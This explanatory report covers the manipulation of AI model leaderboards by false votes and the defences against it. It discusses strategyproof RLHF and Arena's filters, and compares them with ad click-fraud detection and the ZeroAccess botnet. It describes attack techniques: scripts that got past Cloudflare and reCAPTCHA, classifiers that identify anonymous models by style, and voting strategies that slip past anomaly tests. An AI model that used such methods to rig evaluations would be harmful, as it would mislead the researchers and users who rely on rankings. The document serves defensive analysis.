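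A cap doesn't stop raters from exaggerating. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who misreport their preferences to get a model that suits them better. One of its examples can be described as a choice between two styles of answer. The first rater cares only about accuracy and the second only about friendliness. Style A scores 0.5 on both qualities, while style B scores 0.75 on accuracy and zero on friendliness. If both raters are honest, style A wins by a total of 1 to 0.75. If the first rater pretends to dislike friendliness, the reported total for style A falls to 0.5 and style B wins. The first rater gains 0.25 by lying, and the second loses 0.5.

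A training method is strategy-proof if no rater can gain by misreporting their preferences. The researchers show that two existing methods for combining different people's preferences aren't strategy-proof. With one of them, a single strategic rater can, in the worst case, make the result almost arbitrarily bad.

If training is fully strategy-proof, the worst-case benefit to a group of *k* raters is at most 1/*k* of what the best model would provide, or a tenth with ten raters. The proof relies on a voting theorem, which implies that a rule nobody can manipulate must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options. Either kind of rule can ignore what most people want.

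Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose a compromise. Their method estimates how much weight each rater gives each feature of an answer, then takes the median across raters. If nine raters give friendliness a weight of 1 and the tenth claims a weight of 1,000, the average is about 101 but the median is still 1. It also allows for uncertainty by choosing the model that would do best under the least favourable plausible estimates.

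Under this method, the possible gain from lying shrinks as each rater judges more pairs. One part of the guaranteed limit on error shrinks as raters are added, but halving it takes four times as many raters. Another part grows with the number of raters, so if the group doubles, each person must make four times as many comparisons to keep that part from growing. Paid raters who judge thousands of pairs might provide enough data, but Arena's early voters averaged fewer than three votes each.

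The results are mathematical and assume that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features. Taking the median can also discard a minority's preferences. If four of ten raters strongly prefer plain language and six don't care, the median weight on plain language is zero. The median protects against false raters only while they are a minority, so someone who controls six of ten accounts can set it anywhere.

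## What do leaderboards do to filter out false votes?

Arena checks visitors before they vote, then filters out some of their votes when it calculates the scores. The checks make false votes slower and more expensive to cast. The filters work on stored records, so Arena can apply a new rule to old votes, and voters may never find out which of their votes counted.

### Checks on visitors

By late 2024, according to Zhao and colleagues, Arena used two services to screen out bots. Cloudflare, a company that handles web traffic for other sites, blocks connections that look automated. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 scores how human each visitor seems without setting a puzzle. The script that Zhao and colleagues ran got past both. Arena also limited how many votes could come from one internet address in a day, but this is only a rough way to limit votes per person, since a whole university may share one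 address and an attacker can use many.

Arena's help pages now describe two kinds of rate limit, one for each model and one for chats overall, and users can't pay to lift them. Arena doesn't publish the exact limits, but they are probably well above ordinary use, since Arena invites people in its FAQ to submit as many prompts and votes as they like.

A limit on battles hinders an attacker more than a limit on votes. In the main simulation in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, moving a model from fifth to fourth place took 322 votes but 18,000 battles. An account that could start only 100 battles a day would take 180 days to do this, so the attacker would have to use many accounts.

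Requiring a login makes each extra account harder to get. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, which Arena has since replaced, named Sybil attacks as a concern and said the site planned to add optional logins. Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement* says some features may require an account. If logins are optional, people can still vote without one, though the site could give those votes less weight. Making logins compulsory would prevent this, but Huang, Nasr and colleagues warn that people may use the site differently once they are no longer anonymous.

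### Filters on prompts

Since July 2025, Arena has described its main filters in its changelog. One limits votes on repeated prompts. For each of the most common 0.5% of prompts, Arena keeps a limited number of votes and discards the rest, which removes about 10% of all votes. Not all of the discarded votes are fake, because many honest visitors type the same greeting or try the same well-known riddle.

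The limit prevents anyone from moving a ranking by repeating a few prompts thousands of times, but it does little against an attacker with many different prompts. The classifier that Min and colleagues tested on the live site was almost as accurate on new prompts as on those in its training data.

Another filter removes conversations in which the user tries to make a model reveal its identity. In early 2024, Arena searched conversations for the names of models and companies, according to Chiang and colleagues. Now an AI model labels prompts that make such attempts, and Arena drops those conversations and any associated with them. The dropped conversations account for less than 4% of votes.

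This filter blocks the easiest way to identify a model, which is to ask it. Huang, Nasr and colleagues found that asking directly revealed the developer or model family more than 90% of the time for seven leading models, but worked poorly on several others and rarely revealed the exact version. The filter does not stop the classifiers described earlier, which recognise a model by its style and work on ordinary prompts.

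In January 2026, Arena rebuilt the system that processes its votes. It said the new version applied the filters more consistently and extended the limit on repeated prompts to the image and video boards. The rankings hardly changed, which could mean that the old system had missed few false votes, or that these filters don't catch the false votes that affect the rankings.

Arena also changed who could vote on videos. Some video battles had taken place on the chat service Discord, where people could vote on clips that someone else had requested. Arena counted only the first two votes in each battle, then revealed the models' names. Since March 2026, only the person who wrote the prompt can vote, so an attacker has to start a new battle for every vote.

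### Comparing one voter with the others

On 17 September 2025, Arena added a filter that removes votes from users with "statistically anomalous voting patterns". It said these users voted arbitrarily rather than based on the quality of the answers. Arena hasn't published the rule, but Chiang and colleagues described a test for this purpose in 2024. *SciArena* (2025), a leaderboard for answers to questions about scientific literature, uses the same test.

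The test compares each vote with past votes on the same two models. Suppose B has won 20% of its past battles with A. If a new user votes for B, the vote gets a *p* of about 0.2, the share of earlier voters who made that choice. A vote for A gets a *p* of 1. The published formula measures surprise in only one direction, so a vote for the model that comes first in the site's list always gets a *p* of 1, even if that model almost never wins.

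The test then combines the user's votes into one total:

$$M = -2\sum_i \ln p_i$$

A vote with a *p* of 0.2 adds 3.2 to the total, one with 0.5 adds 1.4, and one with 1 adds nothing. The site flags the user if the total exceeds a threshold that rises with the number of votes. It checks at five random points in the user's first 100 votes, so that users can't behave well only when they are checked. At the stricter of the two settings Chiang and colleagues tried, an honest user has at most a 2% chance of exceeding the threshold at each check.

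The number of votes needed to flag a user depends on which models the user favours. Ignoring ties, someone who keeps voting for models that usually win 20% of their battles passes the threshold of 48.0 after 15 votes, with a total of 48.3. Voting for a model that usually wins half its battles adds only 1.4 to the total, while the threshold rises by more than 2 with each vote. The test therefore never flags someone who keeps voting for such a model.

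Under the published formula, the test flags a user in the long run only if their *p* values average below about 37%. It can therefore catch someone promoting a weak model, but not someone promoting a contender for first place, because that model's wins are unsurprising.

The small trial described earlier provides little evidence about deliberate attacks, because Chiang and colleagues chose its anomalous users for their odd prompts, not for trying to change the ranking. The anomalous users that the test missed had behaved normally some of the time. The researchers called the method a first step. They tried more rigorous versions, but these were worse at detecting anomalous users.

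Huang, Nasr and colleagues proposed flagging users whose votes would be improbable for an honest voter. Their test uses the current ratings to calculate how likely an honest voter would be to make each of the user's choices, then multiplies these probabilities together. It calculates the same product for many simulated honest voters, and the site flags the user if fewer than 1% of them have a product at least as low.

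This test needs many votes if the models are close. Suppose honest voters pick the better model in every pair 75% of the time. Someone who votes at random will pick the worse model too often, and the test would catch 41% of these random voters after 20 votes each and 90% after 50. If honest voters pick the better model only 55% of the time, catching 90% would take about 1,300 votes each. In the data that Huang, Nasr and colleagues used, the average user had cast 3.5 votes. The test therefore can't judge most individual voters, and an attacker with many accounts can keep each one below the number of votes the test needs.

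Arena has published the share of votes that its prompt filters remove, but not the share that its voter filter removes. It also hasn't published the voter filter's detection rate, its false-positive rate or the number of accounts it has excluded. Publishing the exact rules would help attackers, but a monthly total would reveal much less. Reddit has released such a figure for its own site.

Outsiders can't work out the missing numbers from Arena's data either. LMArena promised in its policy to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025, but in its April 2026 policy Arena promises only "a fraction of the data". Even a complete set of the counted votes wouldn't show which votes Arena had removed.

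### Voters who copy the ranking

Huang, Nasr and colleagues found that an attacker could "easily avoid" their test by voting for the chosen model whenever it appears and following the public ranking in every other battle. Such an attacker would nearly always agree with other voters. With 129 models in rotation, only about one vote in 65 would be for the chosen model, too few to stand out. The other votes do little harm because they mostly confirm the existing order.

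One proposed defense is for the operator to add small random errors to the ratings before publishing them and keep the real ratings private. Honest voters judge the answers, so their votes still match the real ratings. An attacker who votes according to the public ranking reproduces its errors. The operator can then calculate how likely a user's votes would be under each set of ratings and flag users whose votes fit the altered set much better. If both kinds of voter behave as assumed, no other test catches more attackers at the same false-positive rate.

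Suppose model A leads model B by 50 points, but the altered board shows B ahead by 50. Honest voters prefer A 57% of the time, while the attacker votes for A 43% of the time. After about 110 votes on pairs like this, the attacker's votes would typically be 100 times more likely under the altered scores than the real ones.

The example changes the gap between the two models by 100 points, but only 26 points separated first place from tenth in November 2026. A 10-point change would distort the ranking less, but reaching the same confidence would take about 11,000 votes. Even a 10-point change could move a leading model three places. Huang, Nasr and colleagues measured this distortion as the average number of places models moved, and found that larger changes improved detection but distorted the ranking more.

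Altered scores would also be hard to reconcile with Arena's other commitments. Researchers, developers and prediction markets rely on the published order, and Arena releases its ranking code and some of its votes so that anyone can check the scores. If the released votes were accurate and complete enough, an attacker could use them to recover the real ratings. The method would also catch only attackers who use the published scores to make their votes look normal. Arena hasn't said that it alters its scores.

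### Defences tested against simulated attacks

Min and colleagues tested three defences against simulated attacks. One suspended users who made the same choice many times in a row, to stop attackers who vote only when the target model appears and abstain from every other battle. If a user abstained 100 times in a row, the site ignored their next 200 votes. With this defence, the target model climbed 80% fewer places.

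The attacker can avoid this rule by varying the choices. The rule could also penalise honest users, many of whom rarely vote, so the site would have to allow long runs of abstentions.

The researchers also tried the test of Huang, Nasr and colleagues. It detected attackers who voted at random when the target was absent, and it detected the strongest attack, which uses every battle to help the target. But when the attacker cast about 20% of the votes as an ordinary user would, the detection rate fell to 20%, and the target lost less than 15% of its gain in rank. A version of the attack that relied only on public scores was hard to detect even without those ordinary votes.

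The third defence discarded unlikely results, regardless of who had voted. If the ratings gave one model more than a 90% chance of winning and the other won, the vote didn't count. At 90%, the strongest attack still raised its target ten places, the same as with no filter. Lowering the limit to 70% reduced the gain to six places, though a similar attack based only on public scores still gained seven.

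A limit of 70% would also seriously damage honest data. It would discard every win by a model rated at least 147 points below its opponent. If honest voters prefer one model to another 75% of the time, the filter would remove all the weaker model's wins and keep all its losses, so the weaker model would appear to lose every battle between them. A good model whose rating started too low would struggle to raise it, because the filter would discard its most informative wins.

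### What an attack costs

Huang, Nasr and colleagues write that it would be almost impossible to stop an attacker with enough money, who could simply hire many people to vote. They therefore judge defences by how much they add to the price of an attack:

$$\text{cost} = \left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil a + N b + D$$

Here *N* is the number of actions, *m* the number each account can perform before the site blocks it, *a* the price of an account, *b* the price of an action, and *D* the one-off cost of identification. The brackets mean the number of accounts is rounded up.

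Without defences, an attacker needs only one account, and the actions cost almost nothing. Moving a model from fifth to fourth place with 18,000 interactions therefore costs about $440, all of it for identification. The researchers reached this figure by assuming that the attacker uses 200 prompts and collects 50 answers to each from each of 30 models, at no more than $2.20 per prompt.

If each account were limited to 100 interactions, an attacker would need 180 accounts. At $1 each, they would add only $180 to the cost of the attack, so the limit's effectiveness depends heavily on the actual price of fake accounts. A stricter limit would raise the cost but also affect more honest users. Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest basing the limit on how much honest people use the site, for example by setting it at the median, but that would restrict the busier half of them.

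A CAPTCHA raises an attacker's cost per action because commercial solving services charge per puzzle. The attacker in this example would face 18,000 puzzles if the site showed one before every battle, but only 322 if it showed one before every vote, or about 1,200 allowing for votes cast after mistaken identifications. Honest users would also see more puzzles if the site showed them before battles instead of votes, but the increase would be proportionally smaller because they vote in a larger share of their battles.

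The defence in the study that costs an attacker the most is to reject prompts that anyone has used before. If the attacker has to train a new detector for each prompt at $2.20 each, 18,000 interactions would cost $39,600. Reaching first place, which took 206,000 interactions in the simulation, would cost about $453,000. The bettor in the earlier example could spend at most $25,000 on false votes without expecting a loss, so even the $39,600 attack would make that bet unprofitable.

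These sums are probably far too high, because a detector like the one Min and colleagues built also works on new prompts. They trained it on answers from 25 models to 4,000 prompts. At the highest price Huang, Nasr and colleagues assumed, collecting those answers would cost about $260, or $3,000 for 300 models, plus a few hours of computing. An attacker would pay this only once, regardless of how many new prompts were added. Cho and Kim's simulation also suggests that an attack near the top of the leaderboard can succeed with a much cruder detector. Rejecting old prompts would therefore mainly stop attackers who depend on a fixed list of prompts.

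### Ranking agents by how people use them

In June 2026, Arena launched a leaderboard for AI agents that doesn't rely on choices between two answers. The site assigns a model at random to each session, records how the work goes, and estimates how much better or worse the results are than an average model's. Arena began with five signals, three of which came from users: whether they pressed "approve" or "disapprove", whether they praised or complained about the work, and whether they accepted the agent's corrections. The other two measured how quickly the agent recovered from failed commands and whether it tried to use tools that didn't exist.

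Arena has since changed the list, and its help pages now describe four signals: task completion, praise versus complaint, response to corrections, and reliability on the command line. In October, Arena began using an AI judge to decide which failed commands were the agent's fault.

Faking a session takes more work than clicking on an answer, but a fake user can still influence most of these signals. A bot can praise an agent's work or complain about it as easily as it can vote. The command-line signal is harder to fake because it depends on what happens when the agent runs a command, but users choose the tasks, and an easy task gives the agent fewer chances to fail. Because models are assigned at random, an attacker still has to work out which one is running, though a long session gives them much more text to identify it from than a single answer does.

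False votes also have less effect when a model has more sessions. Arena recorded 128,244 sessions in one week, or about 3,200 per model if 40 models had shared them equally. If every session had a verdict and users approved 60% of a model's sessions, about 82 false approvals would raise that figure to 61%. An attacker with a 1-in-40 chance of getting the target model would need about 3,300 sessions to cast them. Fewer would be enough if many honest users never press either button. Arena averages the signals, so a change in one has a smaller effect on the overall score, but a single false session can affect several signals at once.

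Arena also gives recent sessions more weight. This helps the ranking recover from an old attack, but it makes false sessions more effective when they come just before a betting deadline.

Arena's *Product Changelog* says that AutoEval, which scores models automatically, uses reward models based on millions of Arena users' preferences. False votes that get through the filters on older boards could therefore also affect AutoEval's scores for models that nobody has voted on yet.

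### A stricter approach

TTS Arena, the leaderboard for synthetic voices, places more restrictions on voters. According to TTS Arena's *Voting*, they must sign in with a Hugging Face account that is at least 30 days old and listen to enough of each clip before voting. The age rule makes it harder for someone to quickly set up a fake-vote campaign, for example after noticing a close race in a betting market, unless they can get older accounts.

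The site gives every vote a risk score based on its timing, voting patterns, device and network. It stores high-risk votes but silently leaves them out of the ratings. Once per session, and again if the risk rises, the visitor's computer must do a small calculation, which takes very little computing for one person but adds up for someone running thousands of sessions.

TTS Arena also looks for groups of accounts that share an internet address or device characteristics and favour the same model. This can reveal a campaign even when each account has cast too few votes to test on its own. When the site finds such a group, it removes the suspicious votes and recalculates the ratings. Like Arena, it publishes no detection or false-positive rates, so outsiders can't tell how well this works.

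TTS Arena lets voters type their own text, but it counts only votes on unaltered lines that the site has picked at random. Attackers therefore can't sway the rankings with text chosen to make a model easy to recognise. The same rule would do more harm on Arena than on TTS Arena, because Arena's rankings are meant to reflect the questions people actually ask.

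## How does the advertising industry separate real clicks from false ones?

Advertising companies, like leaderboard operators, have to decide which anonymous clicks to count. In advertising, though, every false click costs someone money, and companies have been refining their filters since the early 2000s. Some let outside auditors inspect the results.

Advertisers can pay a set price per thousand appearances of an ad, or pay only when a visitor clicks, buys something or takes another agreed step, such as filling in a form. According to Alexander Tuzhilin's *The Lane's Gifts v. Google Report*, a 2006 study of how Google handled false clicks, the company charged for views when it began selling search ads in 2000 and switched to clicks in February 2002. A year later it launched AdSense, which places ads on other people's websites and shares the revenue with their owners. Owners keep about 70%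 of the price of each click, according to *Measuring and Fingerprinting Click-Spam in Ad Networks*, by Dave, Guha and Zhang.

Suppose advertisers pay $1 per click. If a site owner uses a bot to click 1,000 times on the ads on their own site, the advertisers lose $1,000, of which the site owner gets $700 and the ad network that placed the ads keeps $300. The network therefore profits from false clicks it fails to remove. Tuzhilin called this an inherent conflict of interest, but concluded that the revenue Google gave up by not charging for such clicks was insignificant compared with what it would lose if advertisers stopped trusting it.

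Middlemen can profit too, by selling site owners extra visitors that are really bots. A company can use up a competitor's advertising budget by clicking on its ads, though it earns nothing from the clicks. Other people click out of anger. CCCOnline's *Search Engines, Ad Networks, and Fraud* describes a blogger who urged readers to search for a Japanese term for credit cards and click on the card companies' ads. Someone can also send false clicks to an innocent website so that the ad network blames its owner. Ads sold by the view have similar problems, since a bot can load a page as easily as it can click.

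### A click doesn't show why someone made it

Google's $90 million settlement of an Arkansas class action allowed an outside expert to examine its methods for detecting false clicks, according to ClickZ's *Google’s Click-Fraud Efforts Deemed ‘Reasonable’*. The expert, Tuzhilin, a professor at New York University, visited the company three times, read internal documents and interviewed more than a dozen members of the team responsible.

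Google called a click invalid if someone had generated it "through prohibited means" to inflate the count. Tuzhilin pointed out that this definition depends on intent, which software often can't determine. Someone who clicks on the same ad twice may be comparing prices or trying to waste the advertiser's money. Even an ordinary double click is hard to classify. A person who clicks again after a quarter of a second hasn't had time to reconsider the product, but one who clicks again after ten seconds might have, so any cut-off in between is partly arbitrary. Google charged for the second click of a double click until March 2005, and Tuzhilin thought it should have stopped well before then.

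Nobody can identify every invalid click with certainty, so an advertising network has to define them by a procedure, such as a set of rules. If the network publishes its rules, cheats can work around them, but if it keeps them secret, advertisers can't check what they are paying for. Tuzhilin called this the Fundamental Problem of pay-per-click advertising. Google kept its rules secret and told advertisers how many invalid clicks it had removed each day, but not which ones. Arena has also kept the rules of its voter filter secret, and it doesn't publish even a total of what the filter removes.

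Tuzhilin suggested that independent auditors could partly solve this, but they work with different data. Google could see searches and clicks across its whole network, but often not what visitors did after reaching an advertiser's site. An auditor hired by the advertiser could see the visits to that site and little else. According to Bruce Clay's *Grokking Google and Click Fraud*, Google complained in 2006 that such auditors counted clicks that had never happened, for example by treating each reload of an advertiser's page as a new click.

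### From instant filters to refunds

Google checked clicks in several stages. It first discarded its own employees' test clicks and unreadable records. Filters then examined every remaining click soon after it happened. Most used simple rules, like the one for double clicks, because they had to keep up with incoming clicks. Google started with three filters in February 2002 and added no more until the summer of 2003. By 2006 it had enough filters that new ones made little difference. Of the clicks that one recent addition flagged, only 2% to 3% had escaped the earlier filters.

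The next stage had no time limit, so the software could search longer periods for more complicated patterns. It raised alerts for people to investigate. Because an alert didn't remove any clicks by itself, Google could set the software to react to weaker evidence. The filters had missed a loosely coordinated attack on an advertiser from several internet addresses, but an alert exposed it. A separate system looked for suspicious site owners and, depending on the evidence, expelled them, warned them or referred them to an investigator.

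Investigators also handled complaints from advertisers. If they couldn't tell whether clicks were valid, Google credited the advertiser. When it expelled a site's owner, it credited advertisers for every click from that site over a certain period, including the valid ones.

Tuzhilin noted that detecting false clicks after the fact was acceptable for Google because it could refund advertisers, but wouldn't be good enough where the damage is irreversible. Leaderboard operators can likewise recalculate scores, but they can't reverse a bet that has already paid out.

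Tuzhilin concluded that Google's efforts were "reasonable", but his evidence was indirect because Google had no sample of clicks that it knew to be real or false, and so couldn't calculate a detection rate. Google pointed out that new filters caught little that the old ones had missed, that the later stages found relatively few invalid clicks, and that refunds after complaints were tiny compared with the charges the filters had prevented. An attack that neither Google nor the advertisers noticed would not have changed any of these figures.

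One piece of evidence didn't depend on Google's ability to spot false clicks. Advertisers got nearly as many purchases and other useful actions per dollar from ads on partner sites as from ads on Google's own site, where false clicks were less common. But Google also automatically reduced the price of some suspicious clicks, which could have kept the number of actions per dollar high even if Google missed many false clicks. Tuzhilin wrote that the evidence as a whole wasn't conclusive enough to satisfy him as a scientist. He also warned that good overall results could hide severe losses for a single advertiser.

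### What each method catches and misses

The simplest method is to look up each visitor on a list. Many bots do legitimate work, such as indexing pages for search engines, and identify themselves, so companies can exclude their visits using an industry list of their names. Other lists cover internet addresses in data centres, where few people browse. The Media Rating Council's *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020), the American industry's main rulebook on false traffic, requires companies to filter addresses at Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres that consistently produce such traffic. Lists cost little, and companies that use the same ones get similar results. But they miss bots that pose as ordinary browsers and connect through infected home computers. They can also exclude real people whose connections pass through a data centre, so one widely used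 list leaves out addresses that people and bots share.

A fingerprint combines details that a browser or device reveals, such as its type, operating system and software version. Detectors check whether these details are consistent. If a system can't display images but has supposedly shown an ad, the visitor is probably a program. Malware on a real person's computer is harder to detect this way because the device is genuine.

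Privacy rules and browser changes also limit the details that detectors can collect. *2024 IVT Interim Updates* (Ivie, Oliveri and Pinelli, 2024) tells companies to assess at least once a year how much this weakens their detection. A missing detail doesn't prove that a visitor is cheating, so companies must also give the clients who use their figures a "decision rate", the share of traffic they had enough information to judge. If they could judge 85 of 100 ad views, the rate is 85% and the other 15 count as unknown. Cheats may hide among the unknowns, so companies that do more advanced detection should also try to tell them apart from people protected by privacy settings. Companies should share the decision rate only with clients they have vetted, because cheats could use it to find where detection is weak.

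Behavioural checks are based on how often, how fast and when someone clicks. In one of Tuzhilin's examples, a visitor clicks on an ad 100 times in a week when the average is four. This is easy to notice, but the same 100 clicks spread over 50 devices would come to only two per device. Hired people are harder to catch. *Towards Trustworthy AI-Empowered Real-Time Bidding for Online Advertisement Auctioning* (2022) describes large groups of workers paid to click on a rival's ads, and says that nobody can distinguish their clicks from normal ones.

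Some fraudsters reuse real people's click patterns to make false clicks look natural. *Clicktok* (Nagaraja and Shah, 2019) proposes two ways to detect this. The first is to search for repeated patterns. In the second, the ad network plants a known pattern of clicks on a user's device, so that it can recognise the pattern if malware there copies and reuses it.

Experts can write rules for spotting unusual behaviour, or a classifier can learn from past clicks. Rules are easy to interpret, but they become harder to maintain and less effective as fraud changes, according to *Multimodal and Contrastive Learning for Click Fraud Detection* (2021). A classifier needs many past clicks correctly labelled as real or false. Tuzhilin thought Google could collect a suitable sample, but some of its engineers disagreed.

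Expelling a dishonest site owner achieves little if they can return under another name. Google therefore looked for accounts that seemed to have the same owner, and investigators checked each case. This can uncover an operation whose individual accounts look harmless, but it works less well against someone who uses different details for each account. It can also wrongly link relatives or colleagues.

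A visitor's behavior after a click is often better evidence than the click itself. A purchase strongly suggests that the visitor was interested. But most real visitors don't buy anything, so this method needs many clicks. If 2% of honest clicks lead to a purchase, there is a 13% chance that 100 clicks from an honest site will produce no purchases. For 500 clicks, the chance is only about 1 in 24,000.

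Google's instant filters didn't use purchase data, because many advertisers didn't share it and most purchases came too late for the filters to use. Cheats can also fake steps that are easier than buying, such as putting a product in a shopping basket. Companies that measure app advertising therefore look at whether people use an app after installing it or delete it straight away.

### Ads that nobody should want

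In 2010, the computer scientist Hamed Haddadi proposed a test that doesn't require waiting for a purchase. An ad network occasionally shows a "bluff ad", whose text or image is irrelevant to the visitor. People who click out of interest should rarely click on it, while a bot that clicks indiscriminately will do so more often. *Display Advertising with Real-Time Bidding (RTB) and Behavioural Targeting* (2016) describes using a high click rate on these ads to identify fraudsters. The network can also use the results to build a list of internet addresses to block.

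Suppose people click on 1 in 1,000 bluff ads by accident and bots click on 1 in 20. If the network shows each visitor 100 bluff ads and flags anyone who clicks on at least two, it will catch 96% of the bots and wrongly flag about 0.5% of the people. But if only 1% of ads are bluffs, a visitor must see about 10,000 ads to encounter 100 bluffs. The network can get a result sooner by pooling data from all the visitors to one site, but it then learns only whether the site is suspicious.

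Bluff ads also take up space that the network could sell, and may annoy users. They don't catch people hired to click on one company's ads, who have no reason to click on anything else. A bot that chooses ads related to the page would probably avoid most bluff ads.

### Looking for sites that earn too much

A dishonest site owner has to pay for false clicks and risks expulsion, so the scheme must earn more than an honest business would. *ViceROI*, by Dave, Guha and Zhang, therefore finds suspicious sites by comparing how much each one earns per user. The method doesn't depend on how the owner produced the clicks, so it can detect both malware and tricks that make people click by mistake.

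Suppose honest sites earn 2 cents per user, and one site uses false clicks to earn 20 cents from each of its 50,000 users, or $10,000 in total. The owner could avoid attention by cutting the false clicks until the site earned 2 cents per user. But the site would then make only $1,000, the same as an honest site of that size, and the owner would still have to pay for the remaining false clicks. The method can therefore discourage cheating even when it doesn't catch the cheats.

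High earnings don't prove that a site is guilty. Saikat Guha, one of the researchers, said that dishonest traffic sellers were taking advantage of some of the sites, and that ad networks could use the results to decide which sites to investigate, according to a news report reposted by Tech World Corner (2013). The method also doesn't work on clicks that rivals or protesters make on ads in search results, because they aren't trying to earn money from a site. UC San Diego reported that a major ad network had already put the approach into practice when the researchers presented it in 2013.

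### Standards and outside checks

The Media Rating Council, a non-profit association of media companies founded in 1963, sets standards for measuring audiences and accredits companies that meet them. Its June 2020 standard is still its main one on false traffic, with later additions such as the 2024 update. The council uses the term "invalid traffic" for all views and clicks that companies shouldn't count, including those from harmless bots. It avoids the word "fraud" because that implies intent, which can't always be established.

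The standard divides invalid traffic by how hard it is to detect. Companies can find "general" invalid traffic, such as known bots and one-pixel ads, with lists and routine checks. "Sophisticated" invalid traffic takes deeper analysis and often human investigators. Examples include infected devices, organised groups of paid clickers and ads hidden behind other ads. The council expects some of these to move into the general category as the industry develops shared lists for them.

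Every accredited digital measurement company must filter general invalid traffic. Filtering sophisticated invalid traffic is optional for many of them, but companies that report audiences by characteristics such as age must filter both. Since 2024 the Media Rating Council has also asked companies to report invalid traffic for each site or app, according to MediaPost's *MRC Releases Invalid Traffic Update, Includes Property-Level Reporting*. This helps advertisers see where invalid traffic is concentrated.

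Independent accountants audit the accredited companies every year. They inspect code, test procedures and generate activity to see how the system handles it, according to the Media Rating Council's *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025). Google, which let Tuzhilin inspect its system only as part of a settlement, is now accredited for how it counts clicks on its search and display ads, according to its *Description of Methodology*. The council keeps audit details confidential, so the public learns that a company passed but not how much false traffic it misses.

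The audits also allow too much error for a close ranking. The council generally treats missed false traffic, or real traffic wrongly removed, as significant once it reaches 5% of the reported total. In the earlier example of a model with 20,000 votes, false votes equal to 1.4% of that total were enough to shift its score by the full margin of error.

Verification firms such as DoubleVerify, HUMAN and Integral Ad Science check whether ads reach real people. They put code in ads or on web pages to collect information about visitors' devices and connections. Their customers include advertisers and companies that buy and sell ad space, and some of the firms also offer tools to site owners, so they aren't fully independent of the businesses whose traffic they check. Advertisers also have to trust methods that the firms keep partly secret.

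The firms can look for bots before or after an ad appears. Many ads are sold in automatic auctions while a page loads, and a buyer who recognises a bot can decline to bid. This saves money, but the council warns that it also helps cheats, who can try different disguises and see which ones attract ads. The council therefore requires accredited companies to filter traffic after the ad appears, when the bot's operator is less likely to notice, and makes earlier filtering optional.

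In 2025 the research company Adalytics reported that ads were still reaching bots despite these firms' services. The council replied that verification firms supply warnings, while the companies that buy and sell ad space decide whether to act on them. An advertiser can therefore pay for accurate detection and still have ads shown to bots if those companies ignore the warnings.

The council plans to release the first part of its AI standards for comment in early 2027 and the second by the middle of the year, according to Rijo (2026) in *Media Rating Council sets Q1 2027 draft for first AI measurement standards*. The council's existing rules apply until then. They don't settle how to count AI agents that act with some human involvement, according to Radio Ink's *MRC Moves to Set AI Standards for Audio Measurement*. An agent might click on an ad because its user wants the product, and a check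 for whether the visitor is human would wrongly count that click as false.

### Declaring who may sell an ad

Some advertising fraud involves false claims about the site rather than false visitors. A seller can charge more for space on a little-known site by claiming that it is on a famous one. IAB Tech Lab, which develops technical standards for online advertising, reported in *Trustworthy Supply Chain* (2017) that well-known sites seemed to have more space on sale than anyone could explain. It introduced ads.txt that year to address this.

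Ads.txt is a public file on a website in which the owner lists each company allowed to sell the site's ad space, one per line. Each line shows the seller's account and whether the owner controls it directly or has authorised a reseller. If someone offers space on a newspaper's site through an account that isn't in the file, a buyer can reject the offer. A related file, app-ads.txt, does the same for mobile apps and internet-connected televisions.

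The current version of ads.txt, 1.1, came out in August 2022. According to IAB Tech Lab's *Ads.txt 1.1 Implementation Guide* (2022), it lets site owners name the business that owns the site and any company that manages most of its ad sales. Buyers can compare these names with sellers.json, a file in which ad exchanges list the sellers they work with.

Ads.txt works only if the entries are accurate and buyers check them. According to a report cited in Blockthrough's *Ads.txt version 1.1 solves this one very important problem*, mislabelled entries were common and costly. Even a perfect file shows only who may sell the ad space, not who sees the ads, so a site owner who buys bot traffic and sells the resulting views through an authorised account will still pass the check.

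## How have ad fraudsters answered each defence?

Early fake clicks came from simple scripts that requested ads repeatedly and from people hired to click. *Characterizing Large-Scale Click Fraud in ZeroAccess* (Pearce, Dave and colleagues, 2014) reported that ad networks by then caught both easily. That may be too optimistic about hired clickers, whose clicks can look like anyone else's, but a script that runs on a few machines is easy to block by its internet addresses. In most large cases since then, fraudsters have used home internet addresses or made other addresses look like home ones.

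### Infected home computers

Blocking lists of data-centre addresses did not stop the ZeroAccess botnet, because its clicks came from computers in people's homes. A botnet is a network of infected computers that one group controls remotely. ZeroAccess's operators began using it to click on ads in 2011, and by August 2013 it had an estimated 1.9 million computers.

The botnet produced clicks in two ways. In the first, an infected computer opened a hidden browser window, loaded a website and clicked on an ad. It did nothing on the advertiser's page, so these clicks never led to a purchase. In the second, the computer's owner searched for something and clicked on an ordinary result, but the malware took them to an advertiser selling something related. These clicks came from real people who might even buy something, and Pearce and colleagues considered them extremely hard to detect.

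The redirected visitors didn't buy enough to look normal, though. The ad network in the study used automatic discounts like those Tuzhilin had seen at Google. Suppose two websites each send an advertiser 100 real visitors, of whom 10 buy something, and one site adds 100 false clicks. Only 5% of that site's clicks lead to a purchase, compared with 10% for the other site, so the network halves the price of its clicks. The advertiser then pays the same per purchase from either site, without the network having to identify the false clicks. Some sellers of ZeroAccess traffic had purchase rates as low as a third of normal, and the network discounted their clicks.

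Pearce and colleagues estimated that the botnet made about a million false clicks a day, which cost advertisers about $100,000 a day even at the reduced price. They started with the 100,000 or so daily clicks that they could confidently attribute to the botnet, doubled this to allow for less certain traffic on the same ad network, and multiplied by five to cover other networks. They chose five because, in a small sample, 367 of 1,766 clicks passed through the network they studied. They valued each click at 10 cents, the bottom of a range of 10 to 30 cents. The real loss could have been several times higher or lower.

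### What the 2013 takedown did

On 5 December 2013, Microsoft and Europol seized the servers that sent click instructions to the infected computers. Clicks from some traffic sellers immediately stopped or fell sharply. But the infected computers could also pass messages to each other. Within hours, the operators used this to send out new server addresses, and some of the clicking resumed. The next day the operators stopped it themselves, with an update that contained the words "WHITE FLAG".

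The fraudsters started again on 21 March 2014, this time without redirecting real people. The botnet was still clicking in August, according to Pearce and colleagues. An article reposted by Vulners says the botnet paused from July and returned again about six months later, no larger than before.

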